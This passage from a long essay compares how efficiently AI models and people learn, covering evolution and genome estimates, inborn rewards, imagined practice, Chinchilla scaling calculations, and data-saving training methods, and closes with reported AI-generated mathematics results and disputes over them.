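The alternative is to change the parameters, which again requires large amounts of data. Patel gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train the model on the same task. He knows of no product that learns different things for different users in this way, and his explanation is that one user provides too little data.

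One proposed method, on-policy self-distillation, would help a model learn more from a single session. One copy of the model keeps everything it learned in the session, and a second copy starts without it. The second copy attempts a task from the same job, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its prediction for each token closer to the first copy's. The model receives a correction at every token instead of one reward at the end. But the method can preserve only what the model learned from its context.

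Training on new material can also make a network forget older skills or become worse at learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that neither problem is universal and that common techniques greatly reduce the loss of learning ability. People disagree about how soon companies will solve the remaining problems. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares Patel's view that continual learning is a major bottleneck, while Amodei has been more optimistic.

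Patel expects a combination of the two approaches. He thinks that by the end of 2027 a model may be able to work alongside a person for a week within one context. Training would then move what it learned into its parameters. A week of work is at least a hundred times as long as the puzzle games in which Astra learned faster than people, and six months of work is about 3,000 times as long.

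## Why people need fewer examples

Earlier experience explains part of the human advantage, as Dubey and colleagues showed with altered video games, and brain size may explain another part. Researchers have also suggested that people inherit a head start from evolution, that inborn rewards guide their learning, that they practise in imagination, that they choose what to learn from, and that the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections. Several could be true at once. But something that helps a child learn a first language from so few words may not help an adult learn to drive in 20 hours.

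### Evolution as earlier training

A language model starts from random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If those years count as training, people have had far more of it than any model. For her AI forecasts, Ajeya Cotra estimated this computation by adding up what all nervous systems have performed since the first animals with neurons. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she assumed that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time and that the average one performed as much computation as a nematode worm. The total over 1.2 billion years is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This "evolution anchor" is 10¹⁷ times the central estimate of a brain's lifetime compute and 2 × 10¹⁴ times what xAI used to train Grok 4.

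In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described evolution as a search for the algorithm by which a baby learns and develops. Her evolution anchor assumes that AI developers would have to repeat the whole search. She considers this conservative and gave it a weight of only 10%.

In an unfinished draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt use the sunlight that reaches the earth to calculate an upper limit on the computation performed during evolution. If living things had turned all that energy into computation as efficiently as the human body does, the total would be 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of the brain alone. The draft also mentions Nuño Sempere's criticism that repeating evolution would require simulating the animals' environment as well as their brains, which would increase the computation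 needed.

These figures describe how much computation the search took, but a baby inherits only what fits in its genome. *The data black hole at the center of AI* and Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, both put the genome at 3 gigabytes. That is too high because it allows a whole byte for each base pair. DNA has four letters, so a base pair takes two bits, or a quarter of a byte. The human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), so it takes up 0.8 gigabytes.

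The correction strengthens Patel's argument that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Leading models take up terabytes. Recording where a synapse leads takes 37 bits, enough to pick out one of 10¹¹ neurons, so a list of all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would be about 600,000 to 6 million times too long for the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly puts the mismatch at six orders of magnitude or more. Only the wiring of very small brains would fit. *A critique of pure learning* reports that the worm *C. elegans* has about 7,000 synapses, and a list of those would take up about 7 kilobytes.

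But the genome can hold rules that produce useful wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* treats the genome as a compressed, less detailed version of the brain's wiring. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network generated the connections of a larger one, which then did as well on two simple tasks as a network that had learned its connections directly. Animals clearly have some inborn wiring. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists mice that respond to looming shapes, newly hatched turtles that head for the sea, and humans who recognise face-like objects before birth. But compression works only on regular patterns, so a genome couldn't hold the equivalent of a model's millions of facts.

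In a discussion of *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, Byrnes says that evolution is more like a search for a good network design, learning settings and reward functions than like pretraining. He compares two artificial networks of 12 layers each. One is convolutional, meaning it applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image, and the other connects every unit to every unit in the next layer. Both start untrained, but they will learn very different things from the same pictures. The convolutional network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. In Chollet's terms, this design is a prior, even though it contains no knowledge of cats.

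Such a design takes up little space, but finding it may still take a long search. A six-digit combination contains only 20 bits of information, yet a thief who has to guess it will need half a million attempts on average. Cotra's "genome anchor" assumes that developers have to search for as many parameters as the genome has bytes, but can use the efficient methods of machine learning. Her median estimate is 10³³ FLOP, which is 100 million times less computation than evolution used, but still 2 million times as much as Grok 4's training.

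Researchers don't always have to search so blindly, because they can also think about the problem or copy the brain, which helped inspire convolutional networks. Language models can also benefit from a prior that takes little compute to learn. The LessWrong essay that argues partly against Byrnes describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules. The patterns contained no language, yet the model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This gain is real but very small compared with a gap of 10⁵.

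*The data black hole at the center of AI* raises another objection, which is that if pretraining only makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn the next skill about as easily as an educated person does, but it still needs hundreds of experts to learn it. This is a good argument against the view that people inherit knowledge that models have to get from text. It doesn't refute the view that people inherit a better way of learning, because that would help with every later skill too.

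### Inborn rewards

Pretraining uses one simple loss function, a rule that scores the model's errors in predicting the next token. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, suspects that evolution gave the brain many specialised loss functions that train different areas and switch on at different ages. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he gives the example of play and exploration, which feel rewarding to a young animal although they only become useful later. Humans also tend from birth to pay attention to faces and voices.

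Rewards of this kind would easily fit in the genome. Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code and that a thousand such lines take up little space. At 100 characters a line, they would total 100 kilobytes, about 1/8,000 of the genome.

It is harder to see how an inborn rule could apply to things no ancestor ever met. Marblestone uses Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a mostly fixed part that steers it, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. If something small and dark skitters towards a child, an inborn circuit makes the child flinch. Other cells learn to predict the flinch from the cortex's activity just before it. Once the child has a concept of spiders, activity in the cells for that concept predicts a flinch, so hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to cause alarm. Marblestone thinks a scientist's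 shame at making a mistake in front of a famous colleague arises in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that the brain's rewards are this elaborate. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory places the steering. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song, and as they practise it, their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from the original. When a bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

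None of this shows that elaborate rewards reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Many of those mouse cells may only regulate the body, and a songbird still practises its song thousands of times. Marblestone himself calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

Curiosity rewards in video games provide more direct support. Programs used to fail at games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring a point. Agent57, as the LessWrong essay describes it, earned extra reward for reaching situations that were new to it, either in the current game or in all its play. It beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common set of Atari games. This shows that curiosity can get a program through games it would otherwise fail, but not that the program can learn them as quickly as a person. Dubey and colleagues'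 program also earned a reward for exploring, yet it needed far more practice than people did.

Inborn rewards also seem a poor explanation for the gap in words. An interest in voices helps a baby pick out speech from everything else around it, but developers already do this for a language model by giving it only text. According to the LessWrong essay, even Byrnes doesn't think rewards explain most of the gap. He thinks the brain has a much better way of learning and planning with a model of the world, which AI researchers haven't discovered yet.

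### Practice in imagination

Someone planning to ask for a pay rise can rehearse the conversation in their head and drop an opening that goes badly. In model-based reinforcement learning, the machine learning equivalent, a program learns to predict the results of its actions and then practises on those predictions, so it can get many attempts out of a little real experience.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this with Dreamer 4, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. They trained a network on 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict the next frames of video from the earlier frames and the player's key presses and mouse movements. The recordings also marked certain events, which served as rewards. The part of the program that chooses actions then practised entirely on predicted video. It chose an action, the network generated what would happen next, and training favoured choices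 that led to predicted rewards.

Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of decisions in a row, without playing the real game during training. Earlier programs that imitated human players did much worse with about 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 trained on 2,500 hours of video, but it needed the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what it could learn from the full set. So a program can learn a lot about how a world works just from watching, as people do. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work.

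Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. AlphaZero learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes says he would still consider the total of 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who imagines a game of chess also stops paying attention to their surroundings, so in people imagined practice replaces real experience rather than adding to it.

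Byrnes seems right about this if the aim is to compare two learners, though a robotics company with plenty of chips and few robots has good reason to count only real attempts. But a person's imagined practice has to fit into their lifetime, whereas each AlphaStar network had 1,100 years of play. Even if people rehearsed at normal speed through eight hours of sleep every night, they would add only 50% to their waking hours of experience. Imagination could explain a thousandfold gap only if it ran far faster than real life. A commenter on the essay thinks unconscious simulations might run that fast, but Byrnes doesn't find that plausible.

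Driving also suggests that a learned model of the world isn't enough to learn from as few examples as people do. Waymo and Tesla both train their driving software inside learned simulators, and the software still uses far more data than a teenager learning to drive.

The brain may have a related advantage that matters more for later skills. While an action is still under way, it seems to estimate how well things will turn out. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of estimator a value function. Dopamine neurons appear to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. A chess player whose expectations drop right after a move can tell which move was the mistake. In GRPO, by contrast, every token in a solution shares one final score. Marblestone told Patel it is "kind of crazy" that this works. But older game-playing programs had value functions and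 still needed huge amounts of practice, so value functions can't be the whole explanation either.

### Choosing what to learn from

Children ask questions, repeat whatever made a funny noise, and get help from adults who can see what they have misunderstood. Getting examples in these ways, rather than taking in whatever comes along, could greatly reduce how many they need. Suppose a child has 1,000 stones in order of weight and wants to find the lightest one that will tip a seesaw. If the child picks stones at random, it takes about 667 attempts on average to test both that stone and the next lighter one. The child can find it in about 10 attempts by always testing the middle stone of those still in doubt.

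A helpful adult could show the child a single stone, the lightest one that tips the seesaw. But this is enough only if the child assumes the adult chose it because it was the lightest. If the child thinks the adult picked it at random, they learn only that this stone and heavier ones tip the seesaw. A learner who can guess what a teacher is trying to show can therefore learn more from the same example.

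In pretraining, a model doesn't choose its text and isn't told why anyone wrote it. Models train mostly on text that someone else wrote, while people learn mostly from the results of their own actions. A commenter on the LessWrong essay thinks learning this way lets people look for the information they lack and get corrections for their own mistakes. The commenter expects AI companies to do more training on the models' own attempts, as they already do in reinforcement learning.

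The evidence from children is encouraging but indirect. The Spanish-learning toddlers who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies, but those who overheard more speech did not. This may be because adults talk to a child about whatever the child is looking at, or because talkative parents differ from quieter parents in other ways.

According to the LessWrong essay, carefully arranged lessons probably don't explain much. Children learn most things without them, and ordering the training text by difficulty did little for BabyLM models. This is a fair objection to the idea that adults supply a good curriculum, but it is less convincing against the idea that children make their own. Children's questions depend on what they don't yet understand, and a fixed order of texts can't adapt in that way.

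A more serious limit is that much of language has to be learned one word at a time. Knowing what "spoon" means doesn't help a child work out what "Tuesday" means, so to learn 10,000 words the child has to meet all of them. With the stones, each well-chosen attempt rules out half the remaining possibilities. Choosing well probably saves more examples when there is a rule to discover, as in grammar or in learning how a machine works.

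### The brain's learning rule

Training software calculates how to adjust each parameter by starting at the network's output and working back layer by layer, a method called backpropagation. The brain probably doesn't use it. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forward, but a synapse works in one direction, and the brain has no obvious way to keep a matching set of return connections. Training also alternates between a forward phase and a backward phase, then updates many layers together, and biologists haven't found anything like this in the brain.

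Nobody knows what learning algorithm the brain uses. Marblestone considers it possible that the cortex uses a crude version of backpropagation over a few layers, or something quite different. He also suggests that any area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model is built to predict only the next token. Such a learner might get more out of each example. The BabyLM results fit this idea, since models that learned to fill in hidden words generally did better than GPT-2 on grammar, but those models also differed from GPT-2 in other ways.

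Even if the brain uses a different learning rule, that rule may not work better on computer chips. The LessWrong essay argues that a rule for neurons has to cope with noisy, imprecise cells that receive only local information. Chips don't have these problems. Researchers have designed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but some run the network several times before each adjustment, some need extra helper networks, and others work badly in large networks. So far none matches backpropagation on the kind of work that leading models do. According to *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used to think backpropagation was less efficient than the brain's method and now thinks it is much more efficient.

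These failures are only weak evidence about the brain, because the learning rules researchers have tested are guesses at what it does. Most of the complaints are also about how much computation the rules use, rather than how many examples they need. A rule that took ten times as much computation per example but needed a thousandth of the examples would be slower per example on a chip but would still explain the gap. Researchers have neither found nor ruled out such a rule.

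### First words and later skills

An inherited prior is the most plausible of these explanations for how children learn a first language. A toddler has had little time to gather experience or practise in imagination, and can't imagine a word they have never heard. It probably also helps that people talk to the child about things they can both see. But the ratio of 10⁵ overstates how much needs explaining, because BabyLM models came close to adults on basic grammar with a child's amount of text. It is harder to explain how children learn so much else in those years, and much of that may come from their senses.

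Inherited knowledge explains little about later skills, since a pretrained model already knows more facts than any person. Better candidate explanations are things people still do when they practise as adults: they notice during an attempt that it is going wrong, ask about the step they don't understand, and work out what a teacher's correction was meant to show. All of these give a learner more information than a pass-or-fail score, so they could plausibly replace many of the hundreds of attempts that a model makes at one task. Imagined practice would help most where real attempts are slow or expensive, but much of the work would shift to the imagined attempts. If the brain has a better learning rule, that rule would narrow both gaps.

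## How far computation can replace data

Larger models need less text, and the brain has more connections than any known language model has parameters, so size might explain why people need so little data. If it does, developers could close the gap by building larger models and paying for the extra computation.

Companies keep the size of their leading models secret. *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with roughly 5 trillion parameters for leading models. The LessWrong essay uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 15 to 20 times larger than these models. The LessWrong essay suggests that the brain grew so large because an animal can't live long enough to collect much more data, but natural selection can give it more synapses,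 though these take energy to run.

Some neuroscientific results suggest that a synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters, which would make GPT-3 less than 1/100,000th the size of a brain. The writer Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds it hard to believe that GPT-3 knows or can do that little compared with a person.

### The most that size can save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It's called the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with its help:

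loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no one can predict text perfectly. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra error from having a finite model, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra error from having finite data.

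*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered about 245 of the original results from a published graph and refitted the formula, because the original fitting program had stopped too early.

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The law sets a limit on how much data a larger model can save. Suppose a developer has already split a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens in the best way. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so a 1% larger model has to train on about 1% less text. That shrinks the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

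α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

and the size term is β/α times the data term. Now make the model infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the developer can cut the training text until the data term has grown by the same amount, to (1 + β/α) times its old value. Since the data term is inversely proportional to D^β, the text can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones. A brain-sized model would save less data than an infinite one. Going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion would cut the data needed by a factor of only 4 to 4.5.

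The saving is larger for a small model that has trained on far more text than the best split requires. The best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter, but companies often go far beyond it because small models are cheaper to run. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, like Meta's smallest Llama 3.1, which has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its size term is at least twice its data term, so removing the size term saves much more:

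(1 + size term ÷ data term)^(1/β) ≈ 55

This calculation uses the original constants as Hoffmann and colleagues printed them, with the exponents rounded to two decimal places. Without the rounding the factor is 78, and with the refitted constants it is 166. The answers differ so much because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the most that any of the models used to fit the law was trained on.

An infinitely large model could therefore match this one after training on 90 to 270 billion tokens. A person's 200 million words are about 270 million tokens, so even that model would need 340 to 1,000 times as much text as a person receives. For Llama 3.1 405B, which is much closer to the best split, infinite size would cut the data needed by a factor of only 6 to 11.

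### Whether people are on another curve

*The data black hole at the center of AI* uses the same calculation, which gives about a tenfold saving in data, to argue that size does not explain people's advantage. It estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data, argues that no increase in parameters could close that gap, and concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

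We can also apply the refitted law to a person, using 100 trillion parameters and 270 million tokens. The size term is then below 0.01 and the data term is 1.7, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from a lack of data. The law predicts that such a model would do no better than one with 74 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 of 2019, trained on 1.9 billion tokens. Either brains learn differently from the models used to fit the law, or the law stops holding long before models reach a brain's ratio of parameters to data.

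The scaling law could well be inaccurate for models with as little data relative to their size as people have. Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, whereas a person receives about three tokens for every million synapses. The five models closest to the human ratio had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their errors were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain these results and left them out of their fit. This limited evidence suggests that the law is too optimistic about very large models trained on very little text, at least with ordinary training methods.

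A newer formula fits such lopsided models better. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla law's errors grow to several percent where models are very large or very small for their data. The law treats size and data as independent, but in their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the law allows. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power *k*:

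loss = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The explanation based on size still fails under the new formula. Two models have the same loss when the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the formula for the saving stays the same and only the constants change. The constants from Videau and colleagues' models give a saving of 2.7, and those from another team's give 7.7. These models had at most 25 billion parameters, though, so applying the new formula to a brain is also a long extrapolation.

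Byrnes rejects the explanation based on size for other reasons. He grants that the brain can coherently be seen as a language model with 100 trillion parameters, but notes that brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. These differences make it risky to apply the law to people at all, but listing them doesn't show how much data each one saves.

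A better objection to the argument from the Chinchilla law is that the law covers only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on each piece of text about once, but a developer with spare computation can do more with the same text.

### Reading the same text again

Training a model on the same text four times is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). After four passes, the benefit of repetition falls quickly. Developers had little reason to look for a better method while new text was plentiful, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by only 3% while the computation used for pretraining quadruples.

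Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. That is somewhat less text than a person receives by adulthood. With standard methods, more passes over the data and more parameters helped at first, but then made the model worse at predicting new text because it had begun to memorise its training data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

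The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by continually shrinking the parameters during training. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, larger models always did better. The avoidable error fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, with an exponent of 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla law. But the higher exponent means only that models gain the benefit of size sooner as they grow. Extrapolated to infinite size, the improved method needed 2.29 times less data than the best standard model.

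Using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, helped more. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the projected result for a single infinitely large model. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The projected factor for infinitely many infinitely large models was 5.17. The researchers repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the savings to hold for larger amounts of text.

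The finished model doesn't have to be large. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, write text. They then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the generated text and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Kim and colleagues report a larger saving in data when a model learns mathematics after pretraining. They trained eight copies of a pretrained Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens with other researchers' settings. They call this a 17.5-fold saving. But those settings worked poorly for small amounts of text. On the same 4 billion tokens, updating the parameters after smaller batches of examples raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of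 the saving may disappear if someone also tunes the larger run.

In 2026 Q Labs, a research company, turned the same problem into an open challenge called Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and may use as much computation as they like. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) started from an ensemble of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained for 32 passes over the text. This ensemble already needed only about a tenth as much data as nanochat, a simple open-source training program used as the reference.

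Their own method gets many models out of one training run. In each cycle of two passes through the text, the training software raises and then lowers the size of its adjustments, which moves the model to a different solution. It saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learns to imitate the one before it. The method then uses a small amount of unseen text to set how much weight each copy's predictions get. After 960 passes in total, the data saving reached a factor of 12.9. This isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because Kim and colleagues measured against a baseline that already repeated the text and had a well-chosen model size.

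This saving takes a lot of computation. The 960 passes took about 10²¹ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is 74 times what the same model would need for one pass over 12.9 times as much new text. Byrnes thinks such rereading, like imagined practice, has little to do with how people compare with machines, and people don't hear each sentence 960 times as children. But 10²¹ FLOP is only about a thousandth of the central estimate for a brain's lifetime compute. Researchers have yet to train a model on the amount of text a child gets while using as much computation as a brain does.

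### Making more text

A model can also train on computer-generated text. The LessWrong essay describes one method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, from a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues. A program first finds pairs of related documents in the training text, and a model learns to write the second document of each pair from the first. It then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and these are added to the final model's training text. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so this method may teach the model how different people express the same idea, which it would otherwise miss.

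Yang and colleagues trained models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens in this way. These models beat others trained only on repetitions of the original text, and achieved up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much real text. However, the method used an outside model to find the related documents, so not all of the models' knowledge came from the original collection.

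Lee and colleagues used cellular automata to generate the language-free patterns that sped up later learning from text by up to 1.6 times. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Each grid followed a different random rule, so a model could predict the next state only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. The researchers discarded patterns that were too regular or too chaotic. Training on the rest prepared a model for language better than training on ten times as much web text.

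That result now looks doubtful. Stern and colleagues reproduced most of the gain with the original settings, then changed the random values that represent each token at the start of training. Both methods improved, but ordinary training improved more and caught up. When training on the patterns left less computation for training on text, the patterns never helped. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better than adding the patterns.

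Stern and colleagues also added the patterns on top of the normal training, which is the relevant test if computation is unlimited. The patterns still helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. Some inborn structure may therefore help a learner with a child's amount of language, but the models seem to lose most of what they learned from the patterns once they begin training on text.

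### The savings multiplied

Nobody has combined all these methods, but we can calculate how much data they would save together if we assume, very generously, that each works fully on top of the others and that results from small experiments hold for the largest models. Bootstrapped pretraining gives 60% of the gain from having 20 times as much text. If every doubling of the data improves the answers by the same amount, that is equivalent to having 20^0.6, or about 6, times as much text.

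| Method | Saving in data |
|---|---|
| Infinite size, by the original Chinchilla law | 8.5 |
| Rereading and ensembles, from Mandal and colleagues | 12.9 |
| Bootstrapped pretraining | 6 |
| Cellular automata, before the retest | 1.6 |
| All four multiplied | about 1,050 |

A gap of 10⁵ would shrink to about 100. The true saving is probably much lower, because Mandal and colleagues already used a model that was very large for the amount of text, and the table counts that advantage twice. Without the rows for infinite size and cellular automata, the product is 77, which leaves a gap of about 1,300.

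Computation could close more of the gap for a small model trained on a lot of text. The model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 56,000 times what a person receives. Making it infinitely large would alone reduce the data needed by a factor of 55 to 166. This raises the combined reduction to a factor of between 6,800 and 20,500, and leaves a gap of only 3 to 8 times. Much of the model's data made up for its small size, so not all of it is evidence of a worse way of learning. But closing this gap would only reproduce a small model's skill at predicting text, and that model can't do most jobs that a person can.

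The LessWrong essay predicts, more optimistically, that familiar methods, including several that language models don't yet use, will close most of the gap. That may happen, since developers have only recently begun to try. On present evidence, computation can make up for perhaps a tenfold to hundredfold shortfall in data, which is less than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

### A model as large as a brain

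Gwern suspects that the experiments stopped too early and used models that were too small. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a model of 10 trillion to more than 100 trillion parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of text. Training would adjust the model in large steps, whose size rises and falls in cycles, to keep it from settling into memorising. Gwern expects the model to perform badly for most of its training and then jump to a solution that works far beyond its training examples.

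The idea draws on an effect called grokking. A small network that learns arithmetic from examples sometimes memorises them all, fails on every new problem, and then begins to solve new ones after much more training. Researchers have seen this mostly in very small networks on simple tasks. Mandal and colleagues also used cycles and a model large for its text, with 18 parameters per token, and reported steady gains with no sudden jump. A brain has about 370,000 synapses for each token a person receives, so their result is little evidence of what would happen at that ratio.

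Gwern calls the proposal speculative, and nobody seems to have tested it. Memory is a harder problem than computation. One pass of a model with 100 trillion parameters over a person's 270 million tokens would take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But at 2 bytes each, the parameters alone would fill about 180 of the eight-chip servers that companies typically use to run a leading model, and training needs several times as much memory. Gwern expects the finished model to remember few facts, so a fair test would have to include hard problems unlike those in its training text.

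## Learning for oneself and producing knowledge for others

If AI models learn far less efficiently than people, one might expect them to be slow at research too. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns hundreds of times less efficiently than a person.
2. Research is a kind of learning.
3. Therefore a model advances research hundreds of times less efficiently than a person.

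The conclusion doesn't follow, because "learning" means different things in the two premises. When we compare people with models, it means taking in what a textbook, a teacher or a collection of web pages already contains. "Hundreds of times" is a fair figure for some kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may make hundreds of attempts at a task that a student does once or twice. Research also involves learning, since a chemist learns something from the result of an experiment, but there it means finding out what nobody knew. A system can be bad at the first kind of learning and good at the second.

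### Two rates

The rate of learning is how fast a system takes in what its data or teachers already contain. Its unit is skill gained per unit of time, such as points on a test per day. It depends on sample efficiency and on how quickly the examples arrive:

skill per day = skill per example × examples per day

A learner with very low sample efficiency can therefore still learn fast. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens in three months processes about 120 billion words a day, nearly 4 million times as many as a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour for sixteen hours a day. Even if the model learned only 1/100,000 as much from each word, it would learn about 40 times as much per day as the person.

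The rate of discovery is how fast a system produces correct findings that were new to everyone and that others can use. Its unit is findings per year, or per dollar if cost matters more than time:

findings per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed

Sample efficiency doesn't appear in this formula, though it can affect both terms. To get from a system's rate of learning to its rate of producing findings, we would need to know how many findings it produces with what it has learned. That number varies a great deal even among people. If Clara took nine years to qualify as a chemist and David took six, nobody would predict from this alone that David will discover 50% more compounds than Clara.

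### Students, proofs and board games

A student who learns calculus in a year learns quickly but discovers nothing new to mathematics. Most education is like this. By the end of a mathematics degree, a student of about 20 has learned results that took mathematicians more than 2,000 years to find.

The forum post *Limits to Learning* argues that copying a known solution is much easier than finding it, and that people who have learned something easily tend to overestimate how likely they would have been to invent it. Its example is numerals. Roman numerals make arithmetic clumsy and have no zero, yet they dominated in the West for over a thousand years. The Hindu-Arabic system came from outside, through Latin translations of Arabic texts in the 12th and 13th centuries. Children now learn it in their first years at school.

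Conversely, a model whose parameters are frozen can make a discovery without learning anything lasting from it. The best-known candidates for such discoveries are the mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, so if each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

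The model may still have been in training during some of the work, though, so its parameters may have changed. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* mentions an earlier claim by OpenAI that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also thinks people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model.

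It is also unclear how many of the manuscripts count as discoveries. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the faulty construction. OpenAI revised 14 others.

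A proof that passes a computer's check may still differ from the one people think they have. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the version written in Lean for the computer to check doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but not in the way the paper describes.

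Another dispute concerns the Yang-Mills equations of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists who advise OpenAI accepted a Lean proof that the theory is mathematically sound, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement excludes. If he is right, the proof may be correct but not prove what OpenAI announced.

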